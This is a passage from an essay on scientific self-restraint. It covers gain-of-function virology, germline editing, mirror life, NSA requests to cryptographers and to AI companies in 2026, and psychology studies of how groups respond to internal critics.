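Many virologists were angry. On a podcast that month, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University said that "you cannot tell scientists what to work on", because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. His colleague Dickson Despommier asked whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like". A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, soon published a statement that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely. That statement also attracted hundreds of signatures. Paul Duprex, one of the group's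 founders, was more conciliatory. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* quotes him as saying that "this is not about people fighting with each other".

*Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) examined who had signed which statement by matching 378 signers with 19,257 of their publications. Scientists who mostly worked on virology or immunology were much more likely to support Scientists for Science, almost regardless of what their collaborators did. The Cambridge signers came from a looser mix of fields, and the best predictor of signing with them was having past collaborators who had also signed.

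Edelmann and colleagues suggest that virologists trusted laboratory safety measures because of what they knew about them, but loyalty to the field would produce much the same pattern. The study also cannot show that collaborators persuaded each other, since people may choose to work with those who already think like them. It does count against a simple financial explanation, because the vast majority of signers on both sides had no direct interest in the experiments. Most of the Cambridge signers would therefore have given up little under their own proposal, so virologists had some reason to regard them as outsiders.

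### The funding pause and its side effects

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Epstein describes it as a response to the accidents, so it is unclear how much the Cambridge statement contributed. Either way, the government gave the Cambridge group most of what it had asked for, including a long risk-benefit analysis by a private contractor in 2016.

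The pause also unintentionally stopped other work. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to suspend all his research on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist then in Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses in 2017. University safety officers took them for a regulated kind and brought the police to her laboratory to confiscate them. She hired a lawyer, and by her account the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. She told Undark that virologists now avoid some experiments that may matter for public health. These are virologists' own accounts, but they help explain why people who did not want to make a pandemic virus opposed the restrictions.

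The health department lifted the pause in December 2017 and began sending risky proposals to a special committee, which reviewed only four over the next seven years. It approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky part of the third and rejected the fourth. Epstein contrasts this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might qualify. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was not being reviewed, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

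### What COVID-19 did to the argument

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory that had received NIH money. Five years later, Epstein found no definitive evidence that the virus came from either the laboratory or an animal market. But the possibility of a laboratory origin turned a dispute among scientists into one between political parties.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Fauci and Senator Rand Paul shouted at each other over whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Epstein thinks this quarrel was about the definition of "gain-of-function". Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work had done. Fauci meant work that required the special committee's review, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not.

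In 2014, the worst that most virologists faced for taking a side was an insult or a delayed grant. After 2020, those who defended the research could be accused of helping to cause or cover up a pandemic. Fauci and the NIH director, Francis Collins, had taken part in private discussions early in 2020 in which participants acknowledged that a laboratory accident was possible. The public learned of those discussions more than a year later, through a lawsuit, and many people saw a cover-up. In *Virology under the microscope*, a large group of working virologists complained of "ill-informed condemnation of virology". One scientist who described a rejected proposal to Undark would speak only anonymously, for fear of a public backlash. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (July 2026) reported that Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions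 about his handling of the pandemic.

Laura Kahn, who has written a book on COVID-19, said that prominent virologists had made it taboo to suggest the virus came from a laboratory. In that atmosphere, a virologist who publicly called for restraint could easily seem to be conceding that the field had caused the pandemic. Nobody seems to have measured how many virologists who favoured tighter rules kept quiet for this reason.

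### From executive order to funding ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a stricter policy. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the order would let the public say "no, don't take this risk", as Reason (2025) reported. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other scientists thought its wording was far too broad.

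NIH suspended 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a policy about pandemics. The deadlines for the new rules passed without any being issued.

In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy, which prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any agent that meets these criteria, whereas earlier rules mostly relied on lists or a narrower definition of pandemic potential. An independent board will review borderline proposals. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money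 for up to five years. The ban does not cover research done without federal money, and extending it to that research would require a new law. However, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report any research of this kind that they do without federal money every year.

Agencies had until mid-November to publish detailed rules, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency's own rules were in place. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its objection was predictable, but Lipsitch was not satisfied either. He had given the Biden administration's 2024 policy an A minus, as Zimmer and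 Mueller (2024) reported. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement the new policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

Restraint has gone further than the Cambridge group asked, and one of the group's founders is uneasy about the result. The group never persuaded its colleagues, but the government controlled the funding and did not need their agreement.

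### Heritable genome editing

Around 2012 biologists learned to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that makes changing chosen genes cheap and fairly easy. Changes to a patient's blood cells end with the patient, but a child whose genes were changed as an embryo may pass the changes, along with any mistakes, to their own children.

Two groups of insiders asked for restraint in March 2015. Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo, and four colleagues published *Don't edit the human germ line* in *Nature*. They wanted scientists to stop modifying human embryos, even in the laboratory. They acknowledged that one motive was concern that a public outcry could hold back treatments like their own, whose effects patients would not pass on to their children. A week later, in *Science*, 18 authors "strongly discouraged" any attempt to produce edited children but left room for laboratory research.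 Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, had organised the meeting that led to this appeal, and Paul Berg and David Baltimore of Asilomar were among its authors.

Colleagues mostly agreed with the narrower request. That December, an international summit chaired by Baltimore concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus". Laboratory research continued, and in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

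In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, despite an informal agreement among scientists to wait. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, including more than a hundred in China who signed a joint statement within days. Baltimore called the case a failure of self-regulation. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. A few American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had raised a public alarm. The informal agreement had discouraged almost everyone else from attempting such births, but people who knew of a violation had no clear place to report it.

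In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. The 18 signers included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They proposed that countries promise not to allow pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself whether to allow them, but would first have to give notice, explain its reasons and establish that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout. Collins supported the idea on behalf of NIH.

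Doudna and Baltimore did not join the call for a moratorium. Doudna also opposed any use at the time, but she preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would be indefinite and offer no path to responsible use. Baltimore had avoided the word "moratorium" at the summits because he expected a firm rule to be hard to reverse as the science changed. These objections do not fit the proposal well, since it had a time limit and described what would happen afterwards. Rivalry may have played some part, because Doudna's university and Lander's institute were in a dispute over CRISPR patents. But Charpentier was on Doudna's side of that dispute and signed the proposal.

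The world never adopted the moratorium, but many countries restrict heritable genome editing. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, though five of the 75 had possible exceptions. No country expressly permitted such pregnancies. Since 2015, the US Congress has used budget laws to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for such work. A third international summit in 2023 still found the practice "unacceptable at this time".

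In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations asked for a ten-year international halt. One ally, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, is an industry body that Lanphier chaired when he made his 2015 appeal. As before, the people asking mostly worked on treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, so they had a reputation to protect and would lose little from a halt.

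By 2025, some companies had investors and employees whose prospects depended on the restraint eventually ending, which was true of almost nobody in 2015. Preventive, an American company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio were pursuing the same goal. The companies said, however, that they would do careful research before attempting any pregnancy.

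### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, compares such a molecule and its mirror twin to a pair of hands, which match but cannot be laid exactly on top of each other. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one version of each, such as left-handed building blocks in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins. A mirror bacterium would need mirror versions of all its handed molecules, and nobody has come close to building one.

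The fear is that natural defences would not work on a mirror bacterium. An immune system detects and breaks down microbes using molecules that have to fit parts of them, roughly as a glove fits a hand. Many of these molecules would not fit a mirror bacterium, so an infected person or animal might respond weakly or too late. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble. A mirror bacterium that could feed itself might therefore spread through soil, water and many kinds of host.

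The danger from mirror bacteria is an inference, since none exist to test. The best evidence comes from mirror molecules. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune response. These properties make them attractive as drugs but would also make a living mirror cell dangerous. The scientists who raised the alarm argued that such a cell could live on nutrients that have no handedness, even if it could digest very little else in nature.

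In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their statement that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections" in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safety features, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the danger is not extraordinary. That condition makes the recommendation a moratorium, though they do not seem to expect anyone to meet it soon. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria.

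The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the signers had worked on creating mirror life. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her attempt to build a mirror cell after talking to colleagues about the risks. Giving up one's own work in this way is unusual in the history of such warnings. Berg put off one experiment in 1971 and lost priority to colleagues, but he never gave up recombinant DNA.

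Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the danger from mirror bacteria too remote to justify restrictions, which he compared to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Other critics accept that nobody should build a mirror bacterium but worry about what other research will be restricted. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, wants a clear line between research on mirror molecules and the creation of mirror organisms. That line is hard to draw because some of the molecules are also steps towards the organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key precursors.

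### What funders and governments have done about it

Funders responded first. Several in the United States have confirmed that they will not support attempts to create mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they fund to avoid enabling it. The scientists behind the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which arranged further meetings and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. The scientists believe no researcher is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

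Official bodies have mostly issued advice. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, then regulating the enabling technologies after more discussion. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) called for work on laws and treaties to begin in parallel because these take so long. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that researchers were getting better at making what a mirror organism would need and had already built several of its basic parts.

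The firmest measure so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund. The warning's signers therefore got much of what they had asked of the US government within two years, in the same document that virologists were protesting. But the policy does not restrict privately funded research, and by September 2026 no government had passed a law against creating mirror life. Scientists were still divided about whether a legal ban made sense at this stage.

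### A stronger argument, or fewer careers?

The argument against mirror bacteria is stronger than the argument against the flu experiments in at least one respect, because mirror bacteria are very unlikely to arise naturally. Flu researchers could say that nature might produce a pandemic virus anyway, and that their work would help people prepare for it. The principle Epstein calls "No Blue Sky" is that nobody should construct a pathogen that would otherwise have almost no chance of causing an outbreak. Building mirror bacteria would clearly violate this principle, while virologists could dispute whether making a particular flu virus did. Chemists can also pursue mirror drugs without building a living mirror cell, so the benefits of building one are harder to see.

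The warning about mirror life also required very little of most biologists. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the work as a minor subfield with little funding, and estimates that mirror life was decades away at the current pace. Adamala and the others gave up a real ambition, but they could keep most of their methods and their laboratories. In 2014, by contrast, Pekosz had to stop all his seasonal flu work.

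Heritable genome editing is a rough test of whether scientists agree on restraint when few careers are at stake. In 2019 hardly anyone's career depended on producing edited children, yet the leaders of the field still disagreed about a moratorium. Low stakes are evidently not enough to make scientists agree on a formal rule, though they may be enough for agreement that nobody should go ahead yet. Doudna and Lander shared that view, and it is also the part of the mirror-life warning with the widest support.

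The best evidence comes from the mirror-life debate, where support weakens as the proposed limits move from mirror bacteria, which nobody is making, to the mirror molecules that laboratories and drug developers already work on. Both limits are meant to prevent the same danger, so the difference in support probably depends largely on who would have to stop. The argument persuaded several people who had something to give up, but its proponents have not yet had to persuade a field with as many grants, students and companies as virology had in 2014.

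## How did cryptographers respond when asked to hold back results?

In the biology disputes, most of the people asking for restraint were scientists. Cryptographers, who design codes and test them by trying to break them, have twice received such a request from a government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. Its reasons for asking were partly secret, so cryptographers had to decide whether to cooperate without seeing all the evidence.

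The agency worries about published research on making codes because foreign governments can adopt codes it cannot read. Published research on breaking codes can alert those governments to weaknesses in the codes they already use, and can endanger the codes that protect American secrets.

Codes also stay in service for a long time. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) noted that the government was still using some equipment from soon after the Second World War and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

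### The warning letter of 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which areas he should stay out of to avoid a conflict, but they would not tell him, so he could not have known what to leave alone.

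In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present more. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports, which covered military uses of cryptography. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own, but the researchers could not be sure of that when they had to decide whether to speak.

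Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In a memo to Schwartz, he conceded that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war. But he argued that businesses now needed good codes too, and that leaving them without any would create a security threat inside the country. Schwartz concluded that publishing was legal, although no court had settled how the export law applied to a scientific talk. He said Stanford would defend Hellman, but "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

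Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their own papers. They wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families they let Hellman, who had tenure, speak for them. Hellman recalled in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that on 10 October the two stood silently on stage while he told the audience to take his words as the students' own. The government took no action.

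The government did act against some inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied through his university for a patent on an encryption device that same month. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not say why or for how long. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

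### Inman's appeal

Inman visited researchers and companies in California to find out why anyone outside government wanted strong codes. He learned that businesses would need them for their computers, but he still worried that foreign governments would adopt them. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. He seems to have sought a law first, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. In 1978 his office called Hellman to arrange a meeting.

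Inman warned publicly in a 1979 speech that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could damage national security. He also called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, a code for banks and other businesses. Declassified documents later showed that the agency had pressed IBM, the code's designer, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two had settled on 56. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit one. Stanford Magazine calls Inman's denial misleading, if not incorrect. That is a serious problem for a voluntary arrangement, because researchers who cannot see the secret evidence have to trust the agency.

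The NSA also had some influence over research money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation that publishing the likely results of two projects would seriously harm national security. The projects belonged to Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method. The NSA offered to fund the work, but Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results, and he protested.

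The foundation funded Adleman that December, on condition that he give it up to 60 days to review any potentially classifiable results before he published them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording and negotiated a milder version. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the affair to the Manhattan Project and the recombinant DNA rules, and wrote that mathematicians had been free from restraint "until now".

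### Voluntary review of papers

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper, but rejected it because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed and thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary plan. None of them had asked for the security clearance that might have let them see the NSA's evidence.

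Under the plan they adopted, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice. Gregory Breit's committee had reviewed fission papers in 1940 on a similarly voluntary basis, but journal editors sent it the papers and usually waited for an answer.

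Davida was the group's only dissenter. He opposed any restraints and argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that government controls were needed.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction, according to Wallerstein. Since cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, a good share must have been cooperating. But they gave up very little by doing so. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to colleagues for comment at the same time, so a paper could be circulating before the agency had read it. Hellman made a similar point about a ban on publication, saying that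 researchers would give 100 talks on their work before submitting it.

The NSA saw this weakness too. Its officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and that this would become more likely as companies drew more people into the field. Inman recalled that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. No count of submitted papers seems to exist after 1982, so it is unclear whether authors stopped sending them gradually or all at once. Meanwhile, the agency relied more on research funding and technical standards, which it could influence without asking each author.

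### What Hellman and Inman thought later

Hellman won the argument but later regretted how he had conducted it. He recalled in 2014 that at the height of the dispute the thought "Forget about what's right" had popped into his head, along with the idea that he would never have a bigger impact on society. Years later he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project physicists tried to explain why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought they had first decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and he recognised that he had done the same.

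He still believes he would have done most of the same things. His 1977 memo gave good reasons for publishing, and they remain good whatever his motives were. But he was disturbed that he might have gone ahead just as confidently with something as harmful as nuclear weapons. He gave this account from memory decades later, but he is unusually candid about an interest that most researchers share when asked not to publish.

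Inman changed his mind as well. He said that few people outside governments had wanted strong encryption at first, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared. By 2014 he was worried about the theft of American designs, including parts of the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect such information.

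### The request to AI companies in 2026

By 2026 some of the people finding weaknesses in codes were working with AI models at private companies, and at first they published their results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported several findings. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already replacing its older codes, unless AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that codes depend on.

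Since the summer, however, companies had also been talking to the government in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials of much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

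The New York Times described a slightly less restrictive request. Summarizing that report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) wrote that the NSA had asked both companies to stop the research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. A company could keep such a team running and still say it had complied.

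When officials went public on 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two assessments may be compatible if the danger is serious but some way off.

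Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement.

| | What the companies disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| **The weaknesses** | They lie in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and are no immediate threat to the public | Which codes have them |
| **The discovery** | Researchers at each company found them separately while testing unreleased models | The methods and exact dates |
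| **The remedy** | New standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share the weaknesses, and both companies will finish switching to them in the first half of 2027 | How exposed anyone who switches later will be |
| **The government** | The companies reported the findings promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when | The NSA's request to pause |
| **Their own restraint** | They restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks | Whether they stopped any research |

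The companies also defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities before release, and cited the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Endorsing that argument would be odd if they had already paused, unless they meant it as polite disagreement with the NSA.

### Did the companies comply?

The AI companies probably paused their cryptography research when asked, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Both said Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, writing at about the same time, thought it unclear whether all the companies had paused. Anthropic published new research on some of the quantum-resistant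 codes on 30 November, though it may have finished that work before any pause began.

Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies handled it. He called encryption a special case, so his support may not extend to other kinds of AI research.

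According to the Reuters sources, some of the AI researchers and cryptographers who would do this work were frustrated that leading American companies had nearly stopped it just when attention was on weaknesses in older codes. The sources did not say how many. Some foreign cryptographers also faced the possibility that the government would classify their work and bar them from seeing it.

### Goldwasser's case for disclosing carefully and continuing

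Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, made the most prominent public argument against a slowdown. She welcomed coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also accepted that a discoverer may need to hold back a result while others assess it and repair the affected systems, but she distinguished this caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself.

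Goldwasser gave two main reasons. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less testing means less reason for trust. And nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would say the same about open testing.

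Her first reason is strongest for the new codes, which most of the world is about to adopt. It is weaker for the old codes because, once users know they must replace them, further work on breaking them may help attackers more than defenders. A pause limited to the old codes would therefore do much less harm than a pause on all cryptography research, but it is unclear from the published accounts which the NSA wanted.

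Her second reason depends on how far behind the rivals are. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories have the same lag in cryptography and are working on it, the pause has already used up around two-thirds of the lead, and the companies will still be replacing their own codes well into 2027. The fear of theft, however, favors the pause, since a result can't be stolen before someone finds it.

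### Many authors and a few companies

In the late 1970s the NSA faced university researchers who could each decide to publish. Publishing earned them recognition, and they had lawyers and the First Amendment behind them. The agency failed to stop them even though there were only a few dozen. In 2026 it needed the agreement of a few companies, whose executives could order employees to stop. Those companies also had other business with the government. VandeHei reported that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, so refusing a request about cryptography could have hurt them.

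The NSA also asked for more the second time. The review scheme affected only publication, while the 2026 request was to stop or shrink the research itself. No one has made public a date or condition for resuming, so it is hard to say whether this is a moratorium or something more permanent.

Publicity helped the academics. Hellman found that newspapers naturally sided with professors over a secretive agency on the freedom to publish, and he and his colleagues concluded that they could win as long as they argued in public. The 2026 request stayed private for weeks, which let the companies act quickly without drawing attention to what they had found, but rumours that Anthropic had broken a major code still spread online. Outside cryptographers could not challenge the request until reporters revealed it in December, and they still cannot check whether the danger justifies it.

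The NSA is now considering firmer rules, according to the Reuters sources. It might require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and ask to see any significant code-breaking result first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that this would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory. Compulsory rules would bear out Davida's 1981 warning that voluntary restraint could lead to compulsory restraint, although that did not happen with the academic papers he had in mind.

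## When do groups listen to their own critics, and when do they punish them?

Szilard and Berg asked their own colleagues for restraint, while the NSA was an outsider to the cryptographers it asked. It is impossible to tell from such cases how much membership mattered, because the requests also differed in substance, timing and the power of the people or agency making them. Psychologists can test the effect of membership in an experiment by keeping the message the same and changing only the speaker.

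### The same criticism from a member and an outsider

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, reported three experiments on how people respond to criticism of their own group. In a typical version, Australians read unflattering remarks about Australians, attributed to either another Australian or a foreigner. People take the remarks better from a fellow member, a pattern the researchers named the intergroup sensitivity effect.

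Groups take criticism better from members than from outsiders, seemingly because listeners care more about whether a critic means to be constructive than about how much the critic knows about the group. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani varied how much experience a foreign critic had of Australia, and it made no difference. Foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as people who had never visited, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it no one else can* (2004). If scientists react the same way, expertise will do little to help a critic whom the field doesn't count as its own, which may have been part of the Cambridge Working Group's trouble with virologists in 2014.

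Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the early experiments had too few participants and relied on questionnaire answers with no consequences. They found the effect again in a larger, preregistered experiment. The gap between reactions to members and outsiders was even wider when participants judged criticism of a group they did not belong to. Wounded pride can't explain that, so part of the effect probably comes from a general rule against criticising other people's groups. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) also replicated the effect, among Black, white and Latino students.

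The effect can also change what people do. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, reports five experiments in which participants prioritized arguing against an outsider's criticism over finishing their own work, even when they had an incentive to finish.

But people can receive criticism well without agreeing with it, and most of these experiments use students and mild criticism. An Australian student who accepts a rude remark about Australians doesn't have to give up anything comparable to a laboratory or a grant. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how researchers will first react to a call for restraint than of whether they will act on it.

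### When membership stops helping

Members who criticise their group get the benefit of the doubt only while listeners trust their loyalty. Three experiments in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* found that members lost their advantage over outside critics when people felt their group was under threat, because people became more suspicious of the members' motives. Conflict with a rival group can have the same effect. When researchers reminded Muslims in Indonesia of the conflict with Christians there, the participants were no kinder to a Muslim critic than to a Christian one. *Keeping it in-house* found that members also lose some goodwill if they criticise the group in front of outsiders.

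Calls for research restraint often run into all of these problems. Szilard and the opponents of the hydrogen bomb spoke up when a hostile country seemed close behind, which is also when colleagues and officials are most likely to doubt someone's loyalty. Virologists who favoured tighter rules after 2020 had to say so while politicians were blaming their field for a pandemic. A critic can avoid the outside audience by asking privately, as Szilard did, but not if the restraint needs a law. Berg's group went public and still won compliance, perhaps partly because molecular biologists in 1974 had competitors but weren't racing a hostile country.

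In the same experiments, reminding people of the importance of dissent and free speech made them more open to criticism from their own side. Such reminders would be easy to try, but their effect in an experiment is weak evidence that they would change how a profession behaves when it feels under attack.

### Do groups judge their own deviants more harshly?

Research on the black sheep effect seems to predict the opposite. The effect is that people judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an equally deviant outsider. The usual explanation is that a member's conduct reflects on everyone else, so the others protect the group's image by condemning the offender or pushing them out.

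Both effects could be real, because the Australian experiments concern what someone says about the group, while the black sheep experiments concern someone who breaks its norms. But a scientist who asks a field for secrecy both criticises its current practice and violates Merton's norm of open publication.

The evidence for the black sheep effect is weaker than its place in psychology textbooks suggests. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel et al., 2023) lists several early studies with very few participants, including one that compared two groups with 28 people in total. With 14 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, experiments this small will add mostly large effects to the literature, even when the true effect is close to zero. Pooling the studies does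 not remove a bias they share, which limits what one can conclude even from *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning et al., 2015), which tested the theory behind the effect, along with two others, on more than 1,100 effect sizes.

Bonetto and colleagues ran six larger experiments in France and the United States, with 1,132 participants. In three of them, Americans read about a fight that either American or foreign basketball fans had started. In others, French participants judged a homophobic 21-year-old or 50-year-old, or a dogmatic person who was either French or Belgian. Overall, participants judged deviant members of their own group and deviant outsiders almost identically, with a difference of −0.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06).

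That interval looks too narrow for 1,132 people, apparently because the analysis treated each person's several answers as coming from different people. Roughly ±0.12 would be more realistic, but even that rules out an effect anywhere near 0.8 in these settings.

The participants may have had little at stake, since a French student might not feel that another 21-year-old's opinions reflect on them. *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect* (Tang, Shepherd and Kay, 2023) did find harsher judgments of members who had committed moral offences, and traced them to worries about the group's cohesion. This would fit the physicists who shunned Teller after he testified against Oppenheimer. A request to pause research is less clearly a moral offence, unless colleagues see it as a betrayal.

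### Dissent on credit

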